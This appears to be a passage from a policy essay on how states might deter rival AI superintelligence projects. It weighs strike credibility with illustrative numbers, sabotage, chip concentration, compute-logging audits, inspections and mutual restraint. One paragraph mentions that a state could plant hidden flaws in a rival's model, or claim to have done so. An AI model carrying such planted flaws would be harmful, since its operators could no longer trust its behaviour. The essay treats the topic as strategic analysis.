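But the stakes are also uncertain. Delaney notes that governments can isolate the systems that control their nuclear weapons from outside networks, and that dozens of warheads might survive even an attack by a superintelligence. In that case, the losing state would keep its deterrent, so it has less reason to start a war now. He also observes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. In 2025, one of the professors Field and colleagues interviewed said much the same of the Chinese public. A government can't credibly threaten war over a danger it doesn't seem to believe in, though it could change its mind quickly.

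The decision to strike could be finely balanced. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that a rival's project will leave it defenceless, and that this would do it 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 200. A strike would do the government 20 units of harm even without a nuclear war, and would carry a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would do 10,000, so S is 120. If the strike would end the project, H is 200 and the government strikes. But if the chance of nuclear war is 2%, S is 220 and it holds back. It also holds back if the chance is 1% but the strike would remove only half the danger, because H is then 100. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a percentage point, so the rival can't predict the decision, and the government that made the threat probably can't either.

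How much of the danger a strike would remove depends partly on how easily the project can move. North Korea needed trucks to move its fuel rods out of Yongbyon, while a developer can copy a finished model to another country in hours. But the copy is of limited use without chips to run it, and Delaney points out that AI computing is still very concentrated. He thinks a shortage of chips might keep China behind even if it stole the best American models. Bombing could therefore slow a project considerably, but the developer would still know how to build the model.

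Threats of sabotage are the most believable, because the attacker can hide its role. Delaney adds that a state could plant hidden flaws in a rival's model, or merely claim to have done so, and make the rival afraid to use the model for military work. No earlier target faced quite this problem, since Iran could at least see which centrifuges had broken.

Suppose a developer's government thinks there is a 3% chance of a missile strike that would cause it 500 units of harm, and an 80% chance of sabotage that would cause it 25. The expected harm is 15 units from the strike and 20 from the sabotage, so the milder threat of sabotage deters slightly more. Neither threat would deter a government that expected to gain hundreds of units from the project.

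These differences make a threat of open attack less credible than the threats against Syria and Iran were, unless the threatening state's leaders are close to panic. They make a threat of sabotage more credible, but a determined rival would accept sabotage more readily than any other punishment.

### Avoiding the known failures

A government that wants to do better than Obama did over Syria could start by working out what a strike would achieve before threatening one. His officials seem to have examined this closely only after the Ghouta attack. For an AI project, planners would need to know which sites matter, how long the owner would take to recover and how the owner would retaliate. They may find that no strike is worth ordering, in which case the government would have to give up a threat it might have liked to make.

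To deal with salami tactics, a state could attach a modest penalty to each step, such as cutting off more of the rival's chip supply as its project grows. It would have to keep some penalties in reserve, because the United States had used nearly all its sanctions on Iran before Iran began raising its uranium enrichment to 60%. But holding penalties back means punishing the early steps only lightly, and a rival that expects to gain a lasting lead may accept each penalty and continue.

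Committing in advance would shorten the delay. A legislature could authorise force beforehand, or the government could publish a timetable for striking once the line is crossed. Either step would raise B, the loss from backing down, and make the threat more believable, but a government that has committed itself will also act on false alarms. With the invented figures in the previous section, only about a third of alarms were correct, so about two in three automatic strikes would hit a country that had made no bid for superintelligence.

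Better information would reduce that risk. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each developer log everything its chips do, so that auditors can see how much computing goes into making AI more capable. In their example, that work takes 66% of a developer's computing in normal times and 20% during an agreed slowdown. They say their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

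Inspectors from a rival state would learn more than an AI company wants any competitor to know. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to keep information from speeding up other developers, and METR was an invited reviewer from the same country. The state demanding inspections would presumably have to admit foreign inspectors too. Delaney lists a cruder alternative for those who favour mutual sabotage: leaving data centres less than fully secure so that rivals can look inside. But anyone who can look inside may also be able to steal the model.

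A government could also decline to name a threshold, which would spare it the embarrassment of failing to enforce a clear one. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries: nobody has said exactly what would get one shot down, and Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never shoot. But a vague threshold encourages developers to test it, and a developer may discover where it lies only by provoking an attack that neither side wanted.

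The last problem is that the threatened state may doubt that giving way will make it safe, as Iran had reason to in 2025 and 2026, when it was attacked during negotiations. A state that threatens a rival's AI project can offer to stop its own at the same line. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate, but that a China frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits. The leading state would then give up its lead in return for the rival's restraint. It could instead try to keep its lead and promise not to abuse it, for instance by training its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but no one could hold it to that promise once it was strong enough to dominate everyone.
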